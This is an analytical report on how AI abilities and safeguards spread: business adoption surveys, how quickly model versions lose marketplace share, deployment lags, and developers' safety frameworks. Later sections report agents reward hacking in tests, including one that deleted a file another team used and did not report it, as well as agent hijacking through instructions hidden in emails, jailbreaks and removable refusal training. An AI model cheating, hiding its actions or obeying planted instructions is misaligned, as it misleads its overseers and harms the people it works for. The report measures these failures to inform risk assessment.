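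In CAISI's own run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, scored 57%. Counting only the models that anyone could buy would have shrunk GLM-5.2's gap to the frontier from 36 points to 20. The effect varies even within cyber skills, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's other main hacking test, a set of 285 security puzzles. A longer lag behind a hidden model helps defenders only if someone outside the laboratory knows what that model can do.

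## Which models people and organisations actually use

Many people never use the best model they could buy or download. To use a particular AI ability, an organisation first has to adopt AI, then run a version that has the ability, and its staff have to switch on the settings and tools it needs. Each step adds delay. About a quarter of US firms used AI by autumn 2026. On a marketplace where changing models is easy, a frontier version loses half its share of spending within twelve weeks. Organisations that validate a system before using it, or that run their own copy of a model, probably keep old versions for much longer, but there are few public measurements of this.

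### Who uses AI at all

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The figure jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of each survey round by the consultancy Kent Applied.

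Because of an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again from 19 October to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change does not seem to have confused many firms.

Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed Census answers from November 2025 to January 2026, when firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. In July, adoption was between 21.5% and 21.8%.

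Big firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Use varies as much by industry as by size. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the rates for May range from around 14% in retail to almost 40% in the information sector.

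Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses once a year. The share using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The 2025 country figures in the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) range from 5.2% in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark. These figures give a rough estimate of the lag in adopting any AI at all. Romania in 2025 was below the EU average for 2021, so it was at least four years behind. Cyprus, with 7.9% in 2024, was about three years behind the EU average. Denmark had reached 27.5% in 2024, so the EU as a whole was more than a year behind it. Most of these lags are much longer than the roughly seven months that open-weight models take to match a frontier record.

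In the UK, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The ONS, the country's official statistics office, also surveyed individuals and found that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education.

### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of AI adoption for the same country and the same months can differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. The table also includes Bonney and colleagues' employment-weighted version of the Census figure.

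| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks, each firm counted once | 18% |
| The same survey, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers who used it for their job every day of the previous week | 12% |
| Firms that use AI according to their executives, weighted by number of employees | 78% |

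Allen thinks most of the disagreement between surveys comes from whom they count. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. A survey that counts every firm once therefore mostly describes very small businesses.

This seems to explain a smaller part of the gap, since weighting by employees raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to the executives' 78%. The rest probably has more to do with who answers and what they count as use. An executive may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form does not. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, and some Census respondents may still have the narrower question in mind and leave out minor uses.

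Staff also use AI without any decision by their employer. Bonney and colleagues found workers using it in 23% of firms, five percentage points more than the share of firms that reported using it in a business function. An employer that has not adopted AI has probably not chosen a version or settings, so its staff will often get their chatbot's defaults.

Payment records give higher numbers than the Census survey. Among customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026 (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports this as more than half of all businesses, which is too broad for data from one company's customers. Benaich also points out that the figure excludes free tools and includes subscriptions that staff rarely open. The highest figure comes from a survey by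 the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars.

Allen reports that about half of Americans used generative AI outside work in November 2025. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarises a June 2025 Census survey that asked about AI use by anyone in the household over a two-month period. In that survey, 57% of adults said someone at home had used AI, most often to search for information.

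Most AI use is light, whichever adoption rate is correct. The ONS found that only 10% of UK businesses that have ten or more employees and use AI use it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all UK businesses of that size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

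For risk assessment, the Census figure is the best guide to how many firms would need to adopt a new precaution. The worker surveys are better for estimating how many people a fault in a popular chatbot could affect. Neither kind of survey records which model people use.

### How quickly a version loses its place

The best evidence on which versions people use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly sales, mainly from 437 archived web pages, and combined them with prices and benchmark results. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They count each fixed set of trained weights as a separate version, even if the developer later reuses the name. Weights don't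 wear out, so when a version loses customers, they have almost always switched to something better.

Zhang and colleagues calculated each version's weekly share of all paid revenue, starting from its fourth week on the marketplace because customers need time to build a new model into their products. Their main sample was 62 frontier versions, those in the top tenth of available models by ability at launch. From the fourth week, the median version lost half of its share in twelve weeks and three-quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4% left. A constant twelve-week half-life would leave 5%, so the constant decay in the simple stock model of the installed base is a fair approximation here. It implies that the average version in use is about four months old.

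Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the share that a model version lost. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers regard models from one company as substitutes. Price changes had almost no effect, since developers rarely change a version's list price after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception to the usual pattern of gradual losses to rivals. It had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing the next version.

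Zhang and colleagues examined 277 applications and found that the decline in a version's share happened within them. It was therefore not explained by the products built on that version becoming less popular, and applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. Half of new frontier versions were among an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching the marketplace.

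The applications also change models at different speeds, and a few very large coding agents change fastest. With each application counted equally, frontier versions lost 5.6% of their share a week on a logarithmic scale, a half-life of about twelve weeks. Weighting by traffic roughly doubles the rate and cuts the half-life to six weeks. An average over queries will therefore make the AI in use look newer than an average over organisations.

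### Nine weeks for programming, seven months for role-play

OpenRouter sorts its traffic into twelve kinds of use, and model versions last much longer in some than in others. The calculation in the last column of the table assumes that the half-life for frontier versions applies to all versions and stays constant.

| Use | Share of classified traffic | Half-life of a frontier version | Use on versions over a year old |
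|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 2% |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 8% |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 9% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 19% |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks | 29% |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 39% |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decay | – |

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues give is that a better model matters more for some tasks than for others. A coding agent fails when its model makes a mistake, while a role-play customer may like the old model's style. In their model of demand, a version's share in a given use falls at the rate

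θ × (1 − *s*) × *g*

where θ measures how strongly customers in that use respond to ability, *s* is the average share that frontier versions hold, and *g* is how fast the ability of the models in that use improves. For programming, θ is 3.0 and *g* is 1.04 standard deviations of ability a year. The predicted decay is 5.9% a week, a half-life of just under twelve weeks, compared with the nine that they measured. For trivia, where θ is only 0.5, the prediction is 62 weeks and the measurement 37.

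Those two predictions are both too slow, but the formula does well on average across the twelve uses. Measured decay averages 0.96 times predicted decay (95% interval 0.77 to 1.10), and Zhang and colleagues did no fitting to make the two agree. The formula clearly fails for translation, where it predicts a half-life of about five months. Translation customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year, so the measurement mixes a long rise in use with the later fall.

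If the formula is right, customers will upgrade even faster when frontier progress accelerates, at least if they can switch freely. Hacking requires similar skills to programming, so skilled attackers probably upgrade about as quickly as programmers. Health and legal questions, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, are among the uses with slower upgrades. Together they make up less than 2% of the traffic, so they barely affect the overall half-life.

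### A smaller share of a much larger market

A version can lose nine-tenths of its market share without losing any customers if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) to 164 trillion by October 2026. Over a typical frontier version's first year, the marketplace's paid revenue grew about twelvefold. If a market grew from $100 to $1,200 while a version's share fell from 10% to 0.9%, the version's revenue would rise slightly, from $10 to $10.80.

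Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after launch, the median version had lost 91% of its share of tokens, but its revenue was only 8% lower. Because list prices seldom change, its token volume was probably about the same. A security flaw in a year-old model could therefore affect nearly as much traffic as it would have in the model's first months, even though the model's market share is much smaller.

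This result depends on OpenRouter's unusual growth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%. The 28 versions also exclude some that developers had already withdrawn. But even a 78% fall would leave more than a fifth of the original volume after a year, compared with 4% of the original share.

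Risk assessors need both measures because the share determines how old the average system in use is, while the volume determines how many people a fault in an old version can still affect.

### When developers switch a model off

Developers retire closed models on dates they announce in advance. Zhang and colleagues collected retirement dates for 141 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The median version stayed in service for 16 months, with company medians from 10 months at Google to 18 at OpenAI. Microsoft normally limits models on its cloud service to 18 months after launch, with exceptions for some models.

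Developers gave final notice of a model version's shutdown a median of eleven months after its release. By then the version's share on OpenRouter had fallen to 2.5% of its peak, and it had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue there. By the shutdown, its share was about 1% of the peak. Retired versions typically stayed in service for eight months after their share fell below a tenth of its peak.

Those last customers are the clearest evidence that old models are still in production. Some kept a version until its developer was about to remove it, although better ones had been available through the same service for months. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small customers may never earn back the cost of switching, because they have to test the new version on their own work and adapt their software to it, while the savings grow with the number of requests. A company that sends a few thousand requests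 a month therefore has little reason to switch.

### Who decides when the model changes

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing a single line of text, and many chose the marketplace for that reason. Large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own chatbots are absent from the marketplace. Zhang and colleagues expect consumer apps to change models at least as fast and validated company systems to change more slowly, but they have no data on either.

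In a consumer app, the provider decides which model people use. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, people got the new model without doing anything. If a provider replaces its default every six months and moves everybody at once, the version in use is three months old on average and never more than six. A new default can still be far behind the frontier, because the provider has to pay for hundreds of millions of people to use it. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, was about fourteen months behind the frontier when it was released.

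Companies that validate their systems have good reasons to keep a model version that works, because each new version has to be checked again. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims, for example, may have to rerun its accuracy tests, check that other software can still read the output, and get approval from its compliance staff before it can upgrade. If the model is closed, the developer's retirement date eventually forces a change. An insurer that adopts each model at launch and keeps it for the full 16 months uses a version that is eight months old on average. If it spends the first six of those months on validation, the average age during use is eleven months.

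Nobody outside can update or withdraw a self-hosted model, so it can stay in use for as long as its owner keeps running it. Owners may choose self-hosting because it keeps the model's behaviour stable and their data on site.

Estimates of how long organisations keep self-hosted models in use are mostly guesses. National accountants assume that ordinary software lasts three to five years. If organisations replace self-hosted models on the same schedule, the average copy is between eighteen months and two and a half years old. The average could be lower at technology companies, where replacing one downloaded model with another may take an afternoon, and higher for tools that public bodies bought from suppliers that no longer maintain them. A survey asking organisations for the name and release date of the model behind each important system would resolve much of this uncertainty, and would cost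 little compared with the adoption surveys that statistics offices already run.

### Settings and tools

People with access to a strong model often leave its most useful features off. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT had a menu from which Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, could choose a reasoning model. Most stayed with the default, GPT-4o. Willison (2025) quotes figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in the days after GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025:

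| Share of users who use a reasoning model each day | Before GPT-5 | Just after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

Eleven months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, 93% of its Plus subscribers did not use one on a typical day. Within days, changing the default more than tripled the share who did. This is good evidence that defaults matter more than availability, although some of the increase may have been curiosity about a new product. Treating an announcement date as the start of widespread use can therefore be badly misleading. Reasoning reached most ChatGPT users when OpenAI changed the product, and even then most of them did not use it every day.

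Changing the default model can also widen the gap. If a provider makes a cheaper model the default, the ability of the average deployed system falls immediately, whether averaged over users or queries, while the frontier stays the same.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) looks at how intensively people use ChatGPT. OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean that AI tools can do much more than typical users ask of them. The company measured it by counting reasoning tokens, the text that a reasoning model generates before it answers. Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

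Power users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so the rest of that sevenfold difference, a factor of about two and a half, comes from sending more messages. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as many per message, not counting their use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

Some business users also leave tools unused. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search. Most of these users therefore seem to know about the tools, though having tried one once doesn't mean they use it regularly.

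OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea of an overhang. Its document, aimed at governments, presents the company's own programmes for schools, health systems and public agencies as ways to close the gap. The word "overhang" implies that the typical user ought to use more, which the data cannot establish. Someone who wants a polite email does not need a long chain of reasoning, and the top 5% of users of almost any product use it far more than the median user. Reasoning tokens measure how much computation an answer took, and OpenAI calls them an imperfect proxy.

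The comparison has selection effects in both directions. OpenAI looked only at Plus subscribers, which leaves out its heaviest users, who pay for a more expensive plan, and its free users, who rarely used reasoning when GPT-5 came out. The typical user is also changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people over 35 account for a growing share of consumer messages, and that many of the countries that climbed fastest in messages per person are outside its established markets. If newcomers start with simple questions, the median can fall even while every user gets more out of the product.

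The sevenfold gap also can't be converted into a lag in months, because it describes a single date and today's median user may never behave like today's power user. Heavy users matter more for misuse, since a determined attacker will find the right setting. The median user matters more for accidents, such as when someone relies on a quick answer even though the same app has a much more reliable mode for that question.

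### Lags by type of deployment

The next table gives the total lag for each type of deployment, which is the average age of the version in use plus its lag behind the frontier at release. The marketplace rows average over tokens, the consumer row over users, and the last two rows over systems. Only the half-lives, retirement dates and lags at release were measured. The marketplace ages are calculated from the half-lives and cover versions that were at or near the frontier at release. None of the rows accounts for settings that users leave off.

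| Deployment | Average age of version | Behind the frontier at release | Total lag | How well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming through a marketplace | 3 months | Little | 3 months or slightly more | Calculated from a measured half-life |
| All uses of a marketplace | 4 months | Little | 4 months or slightly more | Calculated from a measured half-life |
| Role-play through a marketplace | 10 months | Little | 10 months or slightly more | Calculated from a measured half-life |
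| Free consumer chatbot on the default model | 3 months | About 14 months | About 17 months | Age guessed; lag at release measured for one model, GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Validated company system on a closed model | 8 to 11 months | Little, if the company chose a frontier model | 8 to 11 months or slightly more | Guessed; the usual limit of 16 to 18 months on a version's age is measured |
| Self-hosted copy of a leading open-weight model | 18 to 30 months | About 7 months | 2 to 3 years | Age guessed, with no upper limit; lag at release measured |

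## How safeguards spread among AI developers

Safeguards spread among AI developers more slowly than abilities do, and some never arrive. Open-weight models match a new frontier record after about seven months. In 2024, a group of companies pledged to publish plans for managing severe risks. Half of them had done so by early 2025, about 16 to 18 months after the first such plan, and several still have none. Protections that run on a developer's servers don't cover a model that people have downloaded. Developers also withdraw safeguards, but nobody can remove an ability from a model that people have already downloaded. The lag therefore differs by safeguard, and an average across all of them would mean very little.

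### What a download includes

Developers train some safeguards into the model, mostly by teaching it to decline requests for help with things like weapons or break-ins. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's abilities, so every downloaded copy includes it. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse.

Other safeguards run on the developer's servers. When a customer sends a request to a closed model, a *classifier*, usually a small model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, can check the request before the main model answers it and the answer before the customer sees it. The developer can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban the worst offenders. These safeguards work only if the developer controls access to the model. Someone who downloads the model can run it without an account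 or the developer's servers. The developer could publish its classifier with the weights, but using it would be optional, and an attacker would leave it off.

The remaining safeguards are organisational measures, such as outside testing before a release or a rule about who can stop a launch. Another company gets these only if it decides to adopt them and pays for the staff.

The usual ways of copying an ability leave out most safeguards. A developer that distils a stronger model keeps the useful answers and has a strong incentive to discard the refusals. Blocks on the stronger model's service may slow the copying of a dangerous ability, as they possibly did for Kimi K3, but the copied model does not come with those blocks.

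Developers probably also have less incentive to add safeguards than to improve capabilities. A developer can use a public benchmark to check whether its model has caught up in programming, and customers will pay for the improvement, but few will pay extra for a model that is harder for other people to misuse.

### From one safety framework to twelve

The best-documented organisational practice is the *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks, which results would require stronger protections, and what those protections would be. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's policy to September 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. Readers can follow later developments in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety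 Policies* (2025) and its earlier editions.

| Date | Companies with a published framework | Months since the first |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| August 2024 | 3 | 11 |
| End of 2024 | 5 or fewer | 15 |
| March 2025 | 12 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 27 |

The figure for the end of 2024 is inferred from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whose November update found that the number had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. METR had already counted 12 in March, so all of that growth came in the first three months of the year, probably because the Seoul pledge had set the Paris summit of February 2025 as its deadline.

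The twelve companies with published frontier safety policies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's page still gave a total of twelve in November 2026, but its text dates from the previous December. A July 2026 review of nine leading companies found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework. Any of the other four could have published one since December 2025.

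The median signatory lagged Anthropic's first version by 16 to 18 months, but that number depends heavily on what counts as a framework. According to METR, all but three of the twelve documents (those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA) contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company would have to strengthen its protections. The remaining nine are fewer than half of the 20 signatories, so if a framework must contain thresholds, the median signatory had still not adopted one after 27 months.

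Which companies adopt safeguards matters even more. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed nor published a framework, and Moonshot AI isn't on METR's list either. These four companies made every open-weight model that matched a frontier record between early 2025 and mid-2026. Smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic do have frameworks, so the practice has spread widely, but not to the companies that make frontier abilities downloadable.

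### What the frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework can be detailed or nearly empty. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a moderately developed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises.

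Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the practices of the best-scoring company on each criterion.

That figure separates two reasons for low scores. Some practices exist at one company but have not spread, while others have not been developed anywhere. The last column of the table shows how much of its gap to 100% the median company could close by copying its peers.

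| Part of the framework | Median | All leading practices combined | Share of shortfall that copying would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 44% |

Slow diffusion is the main problem in governance, where companies could copy practices from banks and airlines as well as from each other. For example, only G42 has a management committee dedicated to AI risk, and only Anthropic describes in detail the role of an executive responsible for it. Companies have much less to copy from each other in risk analysis, where they all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

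On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading laboratories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the five could learn from the other companies, but also that a company can more easily publish ambitious promises if its models are unlikely to trigger them soon.

The 54% is probably a little too high, because scoring involves judgment and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favours generous errors. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The larger limitation is that the study scores documents rather than behaviour. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a vague policy would score too low.

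### Grades for wider safety practices

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence up to early June 2026 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and results on safety benchmarks. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

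| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Index score | Grade compared with winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | Unchanged |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | Unchanged |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | Higher |
| Z.ai | No framework | 0.88 | Lower |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.87 | Unchanged |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | Lower |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 0.47 | Lower |
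| Mistral | No framework | 0.33 | Not graded |

OpenAI's change is unclear because the index gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another. The three clear falls were all in the lower half of the table, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades. If safeguards were spreading from the leaders to the rest, the lower scores should have risen. Only Meta's did. But half a year is a short time, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades even if a company's practices had not changed.

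xAI has a framework and still scored below two companies that have none. Counting frameworks is evidently a poor way to measure how far other safeguards have spread. Even the leaders lacked some practices. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company.

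The grades partly reflect what companies publish, and publication has become less common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, models and users. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the drop may overstate how much more secretive the same companies became. Less disclosure also makes the lag in every other safeguard harder to measure, because outsiders can't tell when a company adopted a practice it hasn't made public.

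### Commitments that companies withdrew

Safety frameworks have changed often since 2023, and some changes have weakened them. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions, five of them in 2026. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its protections fell short. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments.

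Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' safety policies in detail. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to certain material. Google DeepMind loosened the third version of its policy, which no longer named the three internal councils responsible for it and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models. That version also broadened the policy to cover manipulation and models that pursue aims of their own.

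A company may weaken the text of an early promise because it has learned that the promise was badly designed, not because it has become less careful. Anthropic published long explanations for its change, but other companies mostly gave no reasons, so outsiders have to guess.

Judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models is the most important of these changes for diffusion. The argument for it is reasonable: if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, withholding that help disadvantages honest customers and protects almost nobody. But when several companies reason this way, each one that lowers its standard gives the others grounds to lower theirs, and weak practices can spread from the followers to the leaders.

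Open-weight models make this worse because nobody can recall them, so any ability they have stays widely available. Google DeepMind assesses some dangerous abilities against what "widely available" models can do. If open-weight models match the frontier after seven months, a safeguard justified by that comparison could lose its justification in the same time. The capability lag would then limit how long the leading companies keep a safeguard, as well as how long defenders have before attackers get the ability.

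### What models refuse

Tests of the models measure their safeguards directly, so they don't depend on developers keeping their promises. The most striking result is for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the frontier in ability. It refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites a report by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it.

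CAISI's results were more mixed. It sent GLM-5.2 thirty clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on known software flaws.

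These results are compatible if GLM-5.2 reacts mainly to openly stated bad intentions. SaferAI may have used tasks without such statements, as CAISI did in its ten attack-building tasks. If so, "refused none" is too harsh as a description of the model's whole behaviour, but it is accurate for practical work, which would help an attacker most.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as anyone with a copy could, but tested the American models through their developers' services with the classifiers on. This is the right comparison for judging which option an attacker would choose. It is weaker evidence of whether Z.ai trains its models more carelessly, because much of the difference could come from the protections around the American models.

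Protection against agent hijacking had spread further. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could take over a model working as an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI's specially designed attacks succeeded sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the American closed models, but later than on other open-weight models. Hijacking hurts the customer who runs the agent, while misuse mostly hurts other people, so developers have a stronger commercial reason to prevent hijacking. Safeguards that protect paying customers may generally spread faster, although a single model is weak evidence for that.

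### How often agents cheat

Safeguards also have to prevent failures that no user wants. An agent cheats, or *reward hacks*, when it takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished, or breaks a rule to finish it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often this happens. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

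OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so other developers have not fully adopted whatever those companies do to discourage cheating.

Safeguards against cheating haven't fully spread within companies either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google may have improved its training between the two generations, in which case the next Flash model should do much better. Or the methods may work less well on Flash models, which Google designs to be fast and cheap. The second explanation would be more worrying because companies tend to use cheap models for high-volume products. In either case, a single rating for Google would hide the difference between its models, which deployers need to know.

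The rates also depend on the test. AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text without leaving the permitted area. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the three successive OpenAI models showed no clear improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios may reflect real progress since then, or the temptations in those scenarios may be easier to resist, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

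### The case for open weights

Defenders of open-weight models respond that closed models can be badly protected too. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading closed models, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that other developers already defend against every weakness it found, and that the strongest protections took more than a year of steady investment. Safeguards thus spread slowly even among companies that fully control access to their models.

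This makes it harder to call closed models safe and open models unsafe, although only a closed model's developer can still fix a weakness for every user.

Another reply is that open weights help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on American frontier models had made them decline to help. Security work often looks like an attack, so a safeguard that blocks attacks will sometimes block security work too. Z.ai also credits its models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

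Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The benefit may depend on the defender, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an incident and most hospitals do not.

Finally, developers can supply safeguards separately from their models. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can add such a filter and regain some of the protection a closed service would have provided. The filter helps prevent some accidents and misuse by the chatbot's users, but it doesn't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of the model. It is therefore useful mainly to deployers who already want to be careful.

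### A separate lag for each practice

Even a single practice can be hard to date, as Z.ai's next model shows. In August 2026 the company announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and let only selected security partners use it in the meantime. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners four months earlier, so the practice appears to have taken that long to reach a leading open-weight developer, which is faster than most abilities spread.

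But Z.ai's restriction was weaker because it lasted only two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After the two weeks, Z.ai released the weights to everyone and acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people changed or used them. Permanent restriction therefore did not spread to Z.ai, and it cannot spread to any developer that publishes its weights.

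| Practice | Starting point | How far it has spread | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published framework | September 2023 | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories | 16 to 18 months for the median signatory |
| Framework with capability thresholds | September 2023 | 9 of 20 Seoul signatories by December 2025 | No median after 27 months |
| Any published framework | September 2023 | None of the four leading Chinese open-weight developers by December 2025 | More than 27 months |
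| Temporary access for security partners only | April 2026 | Z.ai, for two weeks | 4 months, in a weaker form |
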